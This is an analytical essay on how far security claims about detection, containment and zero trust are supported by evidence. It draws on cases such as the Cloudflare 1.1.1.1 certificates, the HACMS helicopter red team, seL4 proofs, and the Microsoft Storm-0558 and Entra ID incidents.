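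One test can't show how common such failures are, but it does refute the general claim that monitoring software will expose a skilled intruder within weeks. Over the next three months, working with CISA, the agency's defenders responded faster to known techniques and detected some they had previously missed. CISA also tests organisations that ask for it, such as the critical infrastructure operator in its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. Those tests examine detection and response too, but an organisation that has requested one may be more alert than usual.

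### Public logs and the 1.1.1.1 certificates

The federal agency's evidence was scattered across many machines. Web certificates are a harder test of the detection premise, because anyone can search the evidence.

Browsers accept a website's certificate if it is signed by a certificate authority they trust, a service like the one the Cornell researchers built. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Many browsers reject a certificate unless they receive proof that at least two logs have received it. The system lets the rightful owner of a name find a false certificate, but does not stop an authority from issuing one.

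The internet company Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the service without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All 12 appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it learned about these from outsiders in September 2025. Fina had revoked some within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 remained valid for 102 days.

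Cloudflare found three failures in its own monitoring. Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Its filters were not good enough, and there were too many certificates for staff to check by hand. Because the alerts produced so many false alarms, the company had not switched them on for all its domains.

Human error added another delay. Somebody posted about the certificates on a public forum on 1 September. Cloudflare received a report through its vulnerability programme the next day and another early on 3 September, but staff misjudged both. Later that morning its team saw a message on a public mailing list. Within about 80 minutes Cloudflare had declared an incident and contacted Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default. Fina revoked the last certificates the following morning, less than a day after the right people understood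 the problem.

An event is *detectable* if it leaves evidence that someone could find, and *detected* once someone who can act on that evidence has understood it. Certificate Transparency made Fina's certificates detectable, but only because Fina logged them. Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one". Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 for lookups do not, so a malicious authority could have kept its certificates out of the logs.

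Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would also have needed to intercept a user's traffic, and Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust Fina by default. Cloudflare could afterwards search the public logs for all its names and confirm that they held no other unauthorised certificates, whereas the federal agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days.

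Cloudflare could have found its first failure earlier by ordering a harmless certificate for one of its own IP addresses and checking whether an alert arrived. Engineers at the records company can run a similar test by starting a fake bulk download from compartment 7 at three in the morning, without telling the staff on duty, and timing how long somebody takes to cut it off. This measures *D* + *R* directly, but only for one kind of attack on one night.

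## Keeping a breach inside one part of the system

When an alert comes hours late, the harm depends on how far the attacker could get in those hours. *Containment* means limiting what an attacker who controls one part of a system can reach from there. The records company relies on containment when it claims that an attacker in compartment 7 cannot spread to the other 19.

Engineers contain breaches by combining least privilege with isolation. *Least privilege* means giving each program and person only the permissions they need for their work. The software that serves compartment 7 needs to read and change the records there, but it doesn't need access to compartment 12. *Isolation* means that a program cannot act outside its permissions even when an attacker controls it. A written policy can't ensure this alone, so some mechanism, usually in the operating system or the processor, has to block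 forbidden access. That mechanism becomes a trusted part of the system.

### Working out what an attacker can reach

Engineers can calculate the limit from a list of permissions. They draw each part of the system as a point, and an arrow from A to B if whoever controls A can take control of B. They start with the set of captured parts, *R*₀, and repeat one step:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ plus every part that some member of *R*ₖ can take over

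When a step adds nothing new, they have the *reachable set*. Suppose the records company's permissions include these:

| Part | Can take control of | Can only send messages to |
|---|---|---|
| Compartment 7 | Maintenance server | Sign-in service |
| Maintenance server | Compartments 7, 8 and 9 | Sign-in service |
| Compartments 8 and 9 | Nothing | Sign-in service |
| Sign-in service | All 20 compartments | Nothing |

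An attacker starts in compartment 7, where a program keeps a key to the maintenance server so that it can upload error reports. The key gives full control of that server, which stores the passwords for compartments 8 and 9. The attacker can get into both compartments but no further, and can reach 150,000 records in total, even though no credential in compartment 7 directly opens another compartment. If the engineers replace the key with one that can only upload files, the attacker can no longer take control of the server, and the limit returns to 50,000 records.

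This calculation ignores the last column, so it assumes that an attacker cannot take over a part just by sending it messages. Every compartment sends login requests to the sign-in service, and if a malformed request could give an attacker control of that service, the reachable set would include all 20 compartments. The figure is 50,000 records if every part withstands the messages it receives, and 1,000,000 if none does. To defend the lower figure, the engineers need a prevention claim for each part that a captured part can send messages to.

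A captured program might also be able to grant itself new permissions, which could make calculations based on the old ones wrong. Research on a helicopter produced some of the best evidence that engineers can prevent this.

### The Little Bird helicopter

DARPA, the agency behind the OASIS programme, tested containment on real aircraft in a later programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The largest of these aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot but carries a safety pilot on test flights. It has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++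 on Linux.

In 2013 a red team attacked the original helicopter. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident it was immune to cyberattack. The red team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers. From there it reached the flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the project, says the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere it chose.

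The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to Little Bird. The engineers first ran the mission computer's old software inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, on top of seL4, a small operating system kernel. This step alone added no security, because an attacker who broke into the virtual machine would still have had access to all the mission software. But it let the engineers divide the software into partitions that could communicate only through channels they had chosen. They rewrote the code for communication, encryption and mission commands in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. They left the camera software in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, and expected it to contain flaws.

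The red team then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt system, and failed to break in. To simulate a successful break-in, the researchers next gave the team *root access* (full administrative control) inside the camera partition. The team also had the source code and the design documents. It could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything outside it. The most it could do was send false data to the mission manager, the program in charge of the flight plan, which checked whatever came from the camera.

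In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight near Mesa, Arizona, with pilots on board. In one attack, a compromised USB device plugged into the helicopter's data-recording socket carried a virus meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into airspace that the testers had declared off limits. Cofer and colleagues report that both attacks failed and that the safety pilot never touched the controls.

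This is strong evidence because the attackers were already inside and could study the code, so the result didn't depend on their failing to find a way in. The comparison with 2013 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from isolation, because the engineers had changed the programming language, the authentication of commands and the layout of the software all at once. The camera test is more direct evidence of the effect of isolation, although it involved one red team and one starting point.

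The rebuilt helicopter still had parts that an attacker must never reach. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a mathematical proof like seL4's. The engineers accepted this because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. Protecting the flight computer therefore depended on the claim that the partitions in between would prevent an attacker from reaching it.

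### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

DARPA writes that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition. Whether that claim is right depends on what researchers have proved about seL4.

A kernel controls the memory and the processor for every other program. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C code. A program running on it can affect something outside itself only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies an object and specifies what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs cannot forge them.

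The researchers wrote a precise specification of the kernel and proved, with software that checks every step, that the C code always behaves as specified. This property is called *functional correctness*. They then proved three security properties. *Authority confinement* means that no component can ever gain more authority than the access policy allows, whatever the programs do, so a captured component cannot add arrows to the permission graph. *Integrity* means that a component cannot change data unless the policy allows it, and *confidentiality* means that it cannot obtain information about another component without permission.

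Suppose the policy allows component A to send messages to component B and nothing else. An attacker who controls A can then change A itself, the buffer where B receives messages, and the part of B's state that records whether it is waiting for one, but not the rest of B's memory. The proof doesn't cover what B does after it reads the message.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out *timing channels*. Two programs that take turns on one processor share its cache, a small, fast memory. When the encryption program runs, it pushes some of the camera program's data out of the cache. An attacker in the camera program can time its next few reads to work out how much was removed. If the amount depends on the secret key, the attacker learns something about the key without receiving a message. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes a processor instruction that erases such traces whenever the processor switches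 between programs. In tests with an experimental version of seL4, it closed all the timing channels the researchers measured within a processor core, but the standard proofs still do not cover these channels.

On the quadcopter, a cryptographic component stood between the radio and the flight computer and forwarded only authenticated commands. The kernel could stop other components from reading the cryptographic component's keys or bypassing it. But if a bug made this component accept a forged command, the kernel would deliver the command as usual. The designers assumed that the component worked correctly and that nobody could guess the key. They also excluded jamming, since anyone with a transmitter can drown out a radio link. They could only specify what the aircraft should do when it loses contact.

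seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel proofs. The hardware must work as its designers intended. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards do, must not overwrite the kernel. The proofs also hold only for particular processors and settings. When the HACMS researchers described their work, they had the full set of proofs for one family of 32-bit Arm processors. With hardware support for virtual machines switched on, they had only the proof of functional correctness. The camera partition was a virtual machine, so the integrity and confidentiality proofs seem not to have covered the configuration that the red team attacked.

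The designers also have to set the permissions correctly. A system like the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in any of them could open a path between partitions. The researchers wrote a tool that generates the permissions from a diagram of the components and proves that the two match. They still had only an informal argument that the diagram supported claims such as "only authorised commands reach the flight computer". Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that building on a verified version of seL4 does not by itself mean that a system enforces isolation.

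DARPA's phrase was therefore stronger than the proofs justified at the time. Engineers had good mathematical reasons to expect the partition to hold, and the red team's failure added evidence about the parts the proofs did not cover. One gap in the proofs has since been closed. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of the year, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that it is finished. The 64-bit Arm version supports virtual machines.

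### Components that fall one at a time

seL4 can separate the camera software from the encryption keys because they run as different components. Inside a single large program there are often no walls at all. The language C leaves the outcome of certain mistakes undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, and compilers are free to assume that programmers never make them. After such a mistake the program may do anything, including what an attacker wants. Thibault, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *SECOMP*, cite reports from Microsoft and Chrome that memory errors of this kind cause around 70% of their most severe security bugs.

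*When Good Components Go Bad* (Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2018) sets out what a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, would have to guarantee if programmers divided a program into components that distrust each other. A component counts as compromised only once it makes a mistake whose result the programming language leaves undefined. Until then it keeps its guarantees, even if attackers already control other components. An earlier definition gave no protection to any component that contained such a flaw, even if nobody had exploited it, so it was of little use for large C programs, nearly all of which contain at least one.

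One example program has three components. A parser reads a request from outside and breaks it into pieces, a responder prepares an answer and sends it out, and a checker tells the responder whether the answer is valid. The programmers want the program never to send an invalid answer. If a malicious request triggers a flaw in the parser, the attacker can pass made-up requests to the responder. But the responder still consults the checker, so the program still doesn't send invalid answers.

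The responder fails if another component calls it before setting it up. An attacker who controlled the parser from the beginning could skip the set-up and take over the responder too. But the parser does the set-up before it reads any request, so an attacker who gets in through a request is too late to skip it. An analysis that treated the parser as hostile from the start would miss this protection.

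If an attacker finds a request that triggers a flaw in the responder, the responder can send out anything. Abate and colleagues therefore suggest a different layout, in which the checker reads the requests and sends the answers, and the other two components only do the complicated processing in between. The answers then remain valid even if the attacker controls both of those components. The checker must be trusted, but it is simple enough to examine closely.

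The formal guarantee concerns a *trace*, a record of the calls between components and of what goes in and out. Take any finite trace *m* that the compiled program can produce while under attack. The compiler is secure if the programmers can always account for *m* in terms of their source code, by replacing the compromised components one at a time and starting the run again:

- The original components produce the beginning of *m*, and then the parser makes an undefined mistake.
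- With a stand-in for the parser, the program produces a longer part of *m*, and then the responder makes one.
- With stand-ins for both, the program produces all of *m*.

Each stand-in has the same interface as the component it replaces but no undefined behavior. Programmers can therefore work out what an attacker could achieve by considering only what a component could do through its permitted calls, without studying the machine code.

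The guarantee covers *safety properties*, which require that some bad event never happens and which a finite trace can refute. An example is "The program never sends an unchecked answer." Secrecy is not a safety property, because checking whether a program reveals a secret requires comparing runs with different secrets. The guarantee would therefore not be enough for the records company, whose main concern is leaks.

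The 2018 proof covered a small, purpose-built language running on an abstract machine with built-in compartments. Thibault and colleagues extended it to C, starting from CompCert, a compiler that already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. Their proofs also stopped at a machine whose definition includes the isolation between compartments. They built a prototype that enforces this isolation with special hardware, but did not verify the prototype.

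Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu (2026), in *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation*, explain why that last stretch is difficult. On a real machine, code sits in the same memory as data, so a captured component may be able to read another component's instructions and act on them. It can also request memory before and after calling another component, and estimate from the two addresses how much memory the other one used. The older proofs assumed that components could do neither. The new proof method still works when components read each other's code, and giving each component its own region of memory prevents them from estimating each other's memory use. Schlosser and colleagues used the method to prove the security of a mechanism that tags each item in memory and checks the tags as the program runs. They did this only for the small language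 of 2018, so C programs still lack a proof that goes all the way down to the machine.

### Flaws in the interfaces

An attacker who captures a component can still make every call that its interface permits. The attacker can send input that triggers a flaw in the receiving component, or trick that component into misusing its own access. These attacks are the danger shown in the last column of the records company's table.

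*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how vulnerable existing programs are to attacks through the interfaces between their parts. Its tool, ConfFuzz, alters the data that one part of a program passes to another, as an attacker in the sending part could, and records when the receiver crashes. The study examined 39 ways of dividing up 25 popular applications, covering 36 interfaces. ConfFuzz produced 15,371 crashes, traced to 629 distinct flaws. Only three of the 39 scenarios had no flaws. In more than 75% of the scenarios, at least one flaw let the attacker cause a forbidden write in the victim's memory. The study assumed that the isolation mechanism worked, so a better kernel would not have prevented these flaws.

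Several research projects moved the secret keys of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, into a protected compartment, so that the rest of the program could request encryption without seeing the keys. The encryption function takes three memory addresses: one for the message, one for the key, and one for the result. An attacker outside the compartment can give the secret key's address as the message address, and the address of a value they already know as the key address. The function then encrypts the secret key with the known value, and the attacker can decrypt it without running any of their own code inside the compartment. Lefeuvre and colleagues concluded that the compartment would have to track where its keys are and refuse such requests, which means redesigning the interface.

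Some attacks also reached parts of a program that never communicate directly with the captured part. In the download program curl, for example, a captured library for web traffic could crash the encryption library because curl passed corrupted data from one to the other. Engineers who check only the parts that communicate directly with a captured one would miss such attacks.

The number of functions in an interface had almost no relation to the number of flaws. The interface between the Apache web server and one of its add-on modules has a single function but had 71 flaws, because Apache passes the module a data structure with more than 75 fields. Interfaces that only send data to the untrusted part had no flaws. This suggests that one-way channels would be safer for the records company. For example, if a compartment sends totals to a billing program and accepts no reply, an attacker in the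 billing program can't use that channel to reach the compartment.

The count of 629 needs some care because not every crash leads to a usable attack, and the programmers had mostly never meant these interfaces to withstand an attacker inside their own program. ConfFuzz may also have missed flaws, since it did not look for leaked data or for attacks that change a value between the check and its use. It did find a flaw about ten years old in the web server Nginx, whose designers had separated its master process from its workers, though an attacker could do little with that flaw.

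### Harmful commands in the correct form

Even an interface without bugs may allow a harmful request. *Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE* (Sutton, 2018) advises red teams facing a formally verified system to ask whether its developers proved the right properties. The HACMS researchers focused on whether commands were well formed and came from an authorised user. They assumed such a user may order anything, including a crash, because they did not think engineers should decide in advance what a military operator may do.

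In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has captured the ground station and can send properly authenticated commands. They work with MAVLink, a common set of more than 300 drone commands. The attacker can tell a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing, because the flight software doesn't check that this is safe. Another attack changes the limit on how fast the drone may pitch up or down. One autopilot sets this limit to 220 degrees a second by default and permits values up to 1,800. Earlier researchers had found that a value of 221 was enough to cause a crash when certain other settings were high. Isolation cannot stop these commands because they arrive through the drone's normal command channel.

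Amorim and colleagues added a monitor that checks each command against rules before the flight software receives it, and used seL4 to stop compromised network software from bypassing the monitor. In simulation, the monitor caught all three types of attack tested and added a delay of at most about six milliseconds. They had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so the test gives little information about unforeseen attacks. They also point out that the monitor would block a skilled operator from opening the parachute early to avoid a collision.

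The records company faces the same difficulty. An attacker who controls compartment 7 can send its clinics a changed drug dose in the format they expect. A rule could reject doses above a safe maximum, but a wrong dose within the normal range would pass.

### How far the proofs reach into an office

Little Bird was a favourable case. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the method suits systems whose layout enforces the property that matters, either alone or with the help of a few small trusted components. The method is less useful if the layout changes while the system is running, or if the system relies on too many trusted components or very large ones.

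An ordinary office network has all of these problems. People join and leave, share folders and install programs, so the permission graph changes every day. The trusted parts include the sign-in service and the administrators' computers, which run large commercial products. Many office machines have 64-bit x86 processors, for which seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof of functional correctness but no proofs of integrity or confidentiality. The cost would also deter most companies. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* says the HACMS aircraft project cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, although that paid for developing the tools as well as two aircraft.

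A perfect kernel could keep two virtual machines on one computer apart. Even if every computer had such a kernel, an attacker could still take the most familiar route and use a stolen administrator's password to log in to the next computer through a permitted channel. The red team that took over every account in a US federal agency's Windows network did not need to break a kernel's isolation if those accounts gave it access to other computers.

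Proofs are more realistic for small pieces of an office network that seldom change, such as a gateway between two networks or a device that holds encryption keys. Isolation is also useful without a full proof. For example, all the major web browsers run tabs in separate processes, which makes it harder for a malicious page to reach the rest of the computer. A company can also calculate reachable sets for its whole network, but it should treat the result as an estimate, because the calculation would miss a database that nobody remembered to list and would be out of date as soon as an administrator granted a new permission. For most of the network, containment therefore depends on access rules that people keep up to date and on the services that enforce them.

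## Zero trust as a premise

Many organisations now describe how they write and enforce access rules as *zero trust*. In older office networks, a firewall guarded the edge and the machines behind it largely trusted one another, so an attacker who got past the firewall could spread with little resistance. In 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the idea that being inside the network should count for less in deciding whether to trust a machine. John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

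*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which NIST published as Special Publication 800-207, is the best-known official description of zero trust. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request, and granting only the privileges the task needs, on a network that the designers treat as already compromised. A company that relies on zero trust therefore assumes that attackers are on its network, and claims that they still can't move from one resource to another.

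They list seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it comes from, so a request from inside the office earns no more trust than one from a café.
3. A person or program gets access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. Each decision depends on current information, such as the account, the state of the device, the time and the user's recent behaviour.
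5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device and may turn away one that lacks updates.
6. Checks come before access and continue during the session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not implement all of them fully. They also point out that an organisation has limited power over its customers. The records company can require clinics to use one-time codes, for example, but it can't inspect every clinic's computers.

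### One request from a stolen laptop

Three components handle each request. The *policy engine* decides whether to allow it. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by opening or closing a connection. The *enforcement point*, often a gateway in front of a resource, lets through only connections that the administrator has opened. These components exchange instructions over a separate channel that ordinary machines cannot reach.

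Suppose the records company puts a gateway in front of each of its 20 compartments. A technician who supports the clinics in compartment 7 leaves an unlocked laptop on a train, and a thief uses it to request a patient's record.

1. Software on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine checks the account with the sign-in service. The account is valid, and the technician entered a one-time code that morning.
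3. The engine looks up the laptop in the company's inventory. It belongs to the company and has the latest updates.
4. The engine applies the rules for compartment 7, which allow this technician to read records there.
5. The engine approves the request, and the administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and the gateway.

An attacker with stolen credentials can get a record even when every check works as designed. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, an attacker who has a human resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to open the employee database.

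The design helps when the thief tries to move on to compartment 12. The engine refuses the request because no rule allows this technician in. On the older kind of network, the thief could have attacked that compartment's server directly, but now its gateway drops any connection the administrator hasn't set up.

The engine can also consider past behaviour. Rose and colleagues describe an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and an engine that sends an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. If the records company adopts that threshold and automatically blocks the account, a thief who copies 100 records a minute gets about 100 of them, but one who copies 99 a day passes 5,000 on the 51st day. The technician would report a missing laptop long before then, but might never notice malicious software on a laptop still in daily use.

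Once the technician reports the theft, staff disable the account. The thief's connection then closes within seconds if the gateway keeps checking with the policy administrator, but it may stay open for the rest of the day if the gateway accepts the morning's approval until it expires.

### What the label leaves out

"We have a zero trust architecture" describes a design. To conclude from it that a breach of one compartment exposes at most 50,000 records, the company's engineers need at least five premises, each with its own evidence:

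| Premise | Evidence that would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every path to the records passes through an enforcement point | An inventory of databases and connections, and scans from inside the network | The forgotten reporting database has no gateway |
| The policies are tight | The full list of permissions, the reachable set calculated from it, and logs of which permissions staff use | The technician's role covers all 20 compartments |
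| The evidence of identity is sound | Tests with deceptive emails and stolen credentials, and a review of how staff replace a lost phone | A caller persuades the help desk to register a new phone |
| No attacker controls the decision service | Attack tests on the policy engine, policy administrator and sign-in service, and a reviewed log of changes to their rules | An attacker adds a rule that opens every compartment |
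| Staff can revoke a session in time | Timed drills, measured at the gateway | A session continues for a day after staff disable the account |

The first premise is hard to establish in an organisation with older systems. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older defences indefinitely, and suggest that attackers may target whatever the organisation hasn't converted. A gateway also checks only the traffic that crosses it. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security is trusted. If one gateway guards three compartments, an attacker in one may reach the other two without another check.

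Policies may also loosen during installation. New rules often refuse legitimate requests at first, so administrators adjust them. An administrator trying to get a clinic working again may grant access to a whole group of compartments and forget to revoke it. The engineers therefore need the list of permissions in force after these adjustments.

A product label or maturity level does not provide this evidence on its own. An assessor could correctly give the records company a high rating for having a policy engine, device checks and one-time codes without finding out whether the reporting database has a gateway or how long a session stays active after it is revoked.

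The engineers' doubts about the five premises are not independent. An attacker who can forge the sign-in service's approval defeats the identity checks, and the engine then applies even the tightest policy to the wrong person. If the doubts were independent, engineers who were 95% confident in each premise could be only 77% confident in all five.

### Trust concentrated in a few services

The main objection to zero trust is that it moves trust from the network and concentrates it in the sign-in service and the policy engine. Rose and colleagues describe the policy engine and policy administrator as the key components of the entire enterprise. The first threat they list is that someone subverts these two, either by changing the rules or by using a compromised policy administrator to open connections that the policy forbids. They advise organisations to configure and monitor both components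 carefully and to log every change for audit. An organisation that follows this advice is still claiming that it can prevent a breach of these components.

Loss of service is another threat. If an attack or a mistake at a cloud provider makes the decision service unreachable, the whole organisation may have to stop work. Other threats include stolen credentials, insiders and encrypted traffic that defenders can't read. An attacker who reads stored traffic records and access policies learns which accounts are worth stealing. An organisation may also find it too expensive to leave a supplier that has had a security failure. Attackers might also trick or impersonate the automated software that helps run the system, because that software may face weaker identity checks than a human administrator.

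Incidents at Microsoft, whose sign-in services many other organisations depend on, show how far the harm can spread.

### The stolen Microsoft key

After a sign-in service verifies a user, it issues a *token*, a signed statement that other services accept as proof of identity. Anyone who steals the sign-in service's signing key can forge a token for any user.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China broke into Exchange Online mailboxes. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens, the key also worked for company and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The group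 read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for old keys that were still active.

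The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its staff had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to realise that the group was forging tokens. Once Microsoft knew which key to cancel, cancelling it appears to have worked at once, since the group immediately went back to sending deceptive emails. But by then the group had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

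Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into the sign-in system itself. It investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but still didn't know when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The Board considered this more serious than a theft with a known cause, because Microsoft couldn't tell whether it had fixed the weakness the group had used.

In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company and gave one of that company's engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. In 2021 the group captured a token from the laptop and reused it to pose as the engineer inside Microsoft. One of Microsoft's suspicions is that this led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence.

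### A flaw that exposed every customer

In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) describes finding a way, in July 2025, to take over almost any organisation that used Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with each other. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. With a token from a test account, Mollema could pose as any user in another customer's organisation, including its most powerful administrators.

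An attacker also needed the customer's identifier, which is public, and an internal number for one of the customer's users. Entra ID assigned these numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes or hours.

The flaw bypassed Conditional Access, the feature customers use to set their access policies, so no customer setting would have stopped the attack. The tokens lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke them. Microsoft's systems didn't log their creation, and an attacker could read a customer's user list and security settings through the old interface without leaving a trace. Changes usually appeared in the customer's logs, but they looked much like a real administrator's. A customer could have had good evidence that its own policies, devices and one-time codes worked, and still been wrong about how much an attacker could reach.

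The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. No known attack has used it. Microsoft fixed it within three days of Mollema's report and found no sign of abuse in its internal data.

### Wiped devices at Stryker

Device-management services carry a similar danger because they can send commands to every computer and phone a company owns. In March 2026, attackers remotely erased tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers worked through the company's Microsoft systems and needed no malicious software. Stryker's medical devices remained safe to use, but its electronic ordering system went down, so customers had to order through sales representatives.

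Based on press reports, the security company SOCRadar says the attackers probably took over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest privileges, and used the wipe command in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. One source told reporters that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Stryker had not confirmed this sequence. According to VPN Central's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations*, it had not confirmed the attackers' claim of more than 200,000 devices either.

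If the reports are right, the devices carried out a genuine command from a valid account. A company could require a second administrator to approve any wipe of more than, say, 50 devices. But an attacker who can create administrators could create the second one too, so the company would have to keep that rule beyond the control of its most powerful accounts.

### Can a few parts be guarded better than many?

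Supporters of zero trust can reply that a company has a better chance of protecting a few services than hundreds of laptops. Suppose the records company has 500 laptops, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. If any compromised laptop gives attackers access to all the records, the company has a 99% chance of exposing them all that year. With working gateways and tight policies, attackers can reach all the records only by compromising the sign-in service or the decision service. Even if attackers concentrate on these two services and have a 10% chance of compromising one of them, the risk of exposing all the records falls from 99% to 10%.

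So the objection is a poor reason to keep the old network, though the 50,000-record limit still depends on no attacker taking control of those services.

There is some evidence that providers can guard them well. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, other large cloud providers had strengthened their identity systems after a wave of attacks in 2009:

- Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged token even if the signature is correct. It also replaces keys automatically where it can.
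- Amazon Web Services has customers sign each request separately, so a thief who copies one can't use it to authorise a different action.
- Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer.

The Board concluded that the intrusion at Microsoft was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. But its account of the other providers came from the providers themselves, and it did not compare how often attackers had defeated each design.

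Microsoft's record also counts against the reply. It had money, expertise and good reason to protect its keys, but it still left a seven-year-old key active. Customers could hardly have discovered this from outside. In November 2023 Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the Entra ID flaw went undetected throughout that programme. Mollema came across it while preparing conference talks.

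Size is part of the difficulty. The proxy in SRI's intrusion-tolerant web server was a small program that its designers could examine closely. Microsoft's consumer sign-in system was more than 20 years old, and its engineers had to keep old interfaces working for other products. Such a service may also attract more capable attackers than any laptop would. Researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for over 20 years and linked it to the 2009 attacks and a 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA.

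Providers can also limit what a stolen key opens. The Board recommends giving customers separate keys and replacing keys automatically and often, such as every month. Microsoft's separate national clouds have their own signing keys, and Mollema thought the 2025 attack was unlikely to have been able to cross into them from the public cloud. The records company could use 20 signing keys, one for each compartment, so that a thief with one key could open only 50,000 records. It would have to store the keys apart, since a thief who can copy one from a shared store can probably copy all 20. Replacing the keys monthly would make a stolen key useless within a month, though the thief might be able to steal its replacement in the same way.

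### What anyone has measured

There is little independent public evidence that zero trust reduces the harm from attacks. In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to develop ways to measure how well it works compared with older strategies. They also surveyed the available products and judged them too immature for widespread adoption.

Five years later, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) described 19 example systems that NIST built with 24 collaborators, mostly companies that sell the products used. Such examples can show that the products work together and allow or refuse the right requests, but not how far a skilled attacker would get. The vendors also have an interest in the results.

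The US Defense Department may be the largest test of zero trust. DOT&E, its office for operational testing, says zero trust is meant to provide effective security even after an adversary has breached networks or devices. The department aims to cover all its unclassified and secret networks before its 2027 budget year ends that September (Resnick 2025, *Zero Trust Sprint Update*).

The Navy's cloud service for office work, Flank Speed, was assessed in the summer of 2023. HSToday's *The Navy’s Flank Speed Service Sets New Standard for Zero Trust* describes this as the first "purple team" assessment by the department's zero trust office. In a purple team, attackers and defenders work together to test a system. This is better evidence than a checklist because someone tries to attack the system. But the assessors were judging the service's maturity, and their office is responsible for promoting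 zero trust across the department. The Navy had also built the service from scratch with zero trust in mind, so the results may not carry over to older networks.

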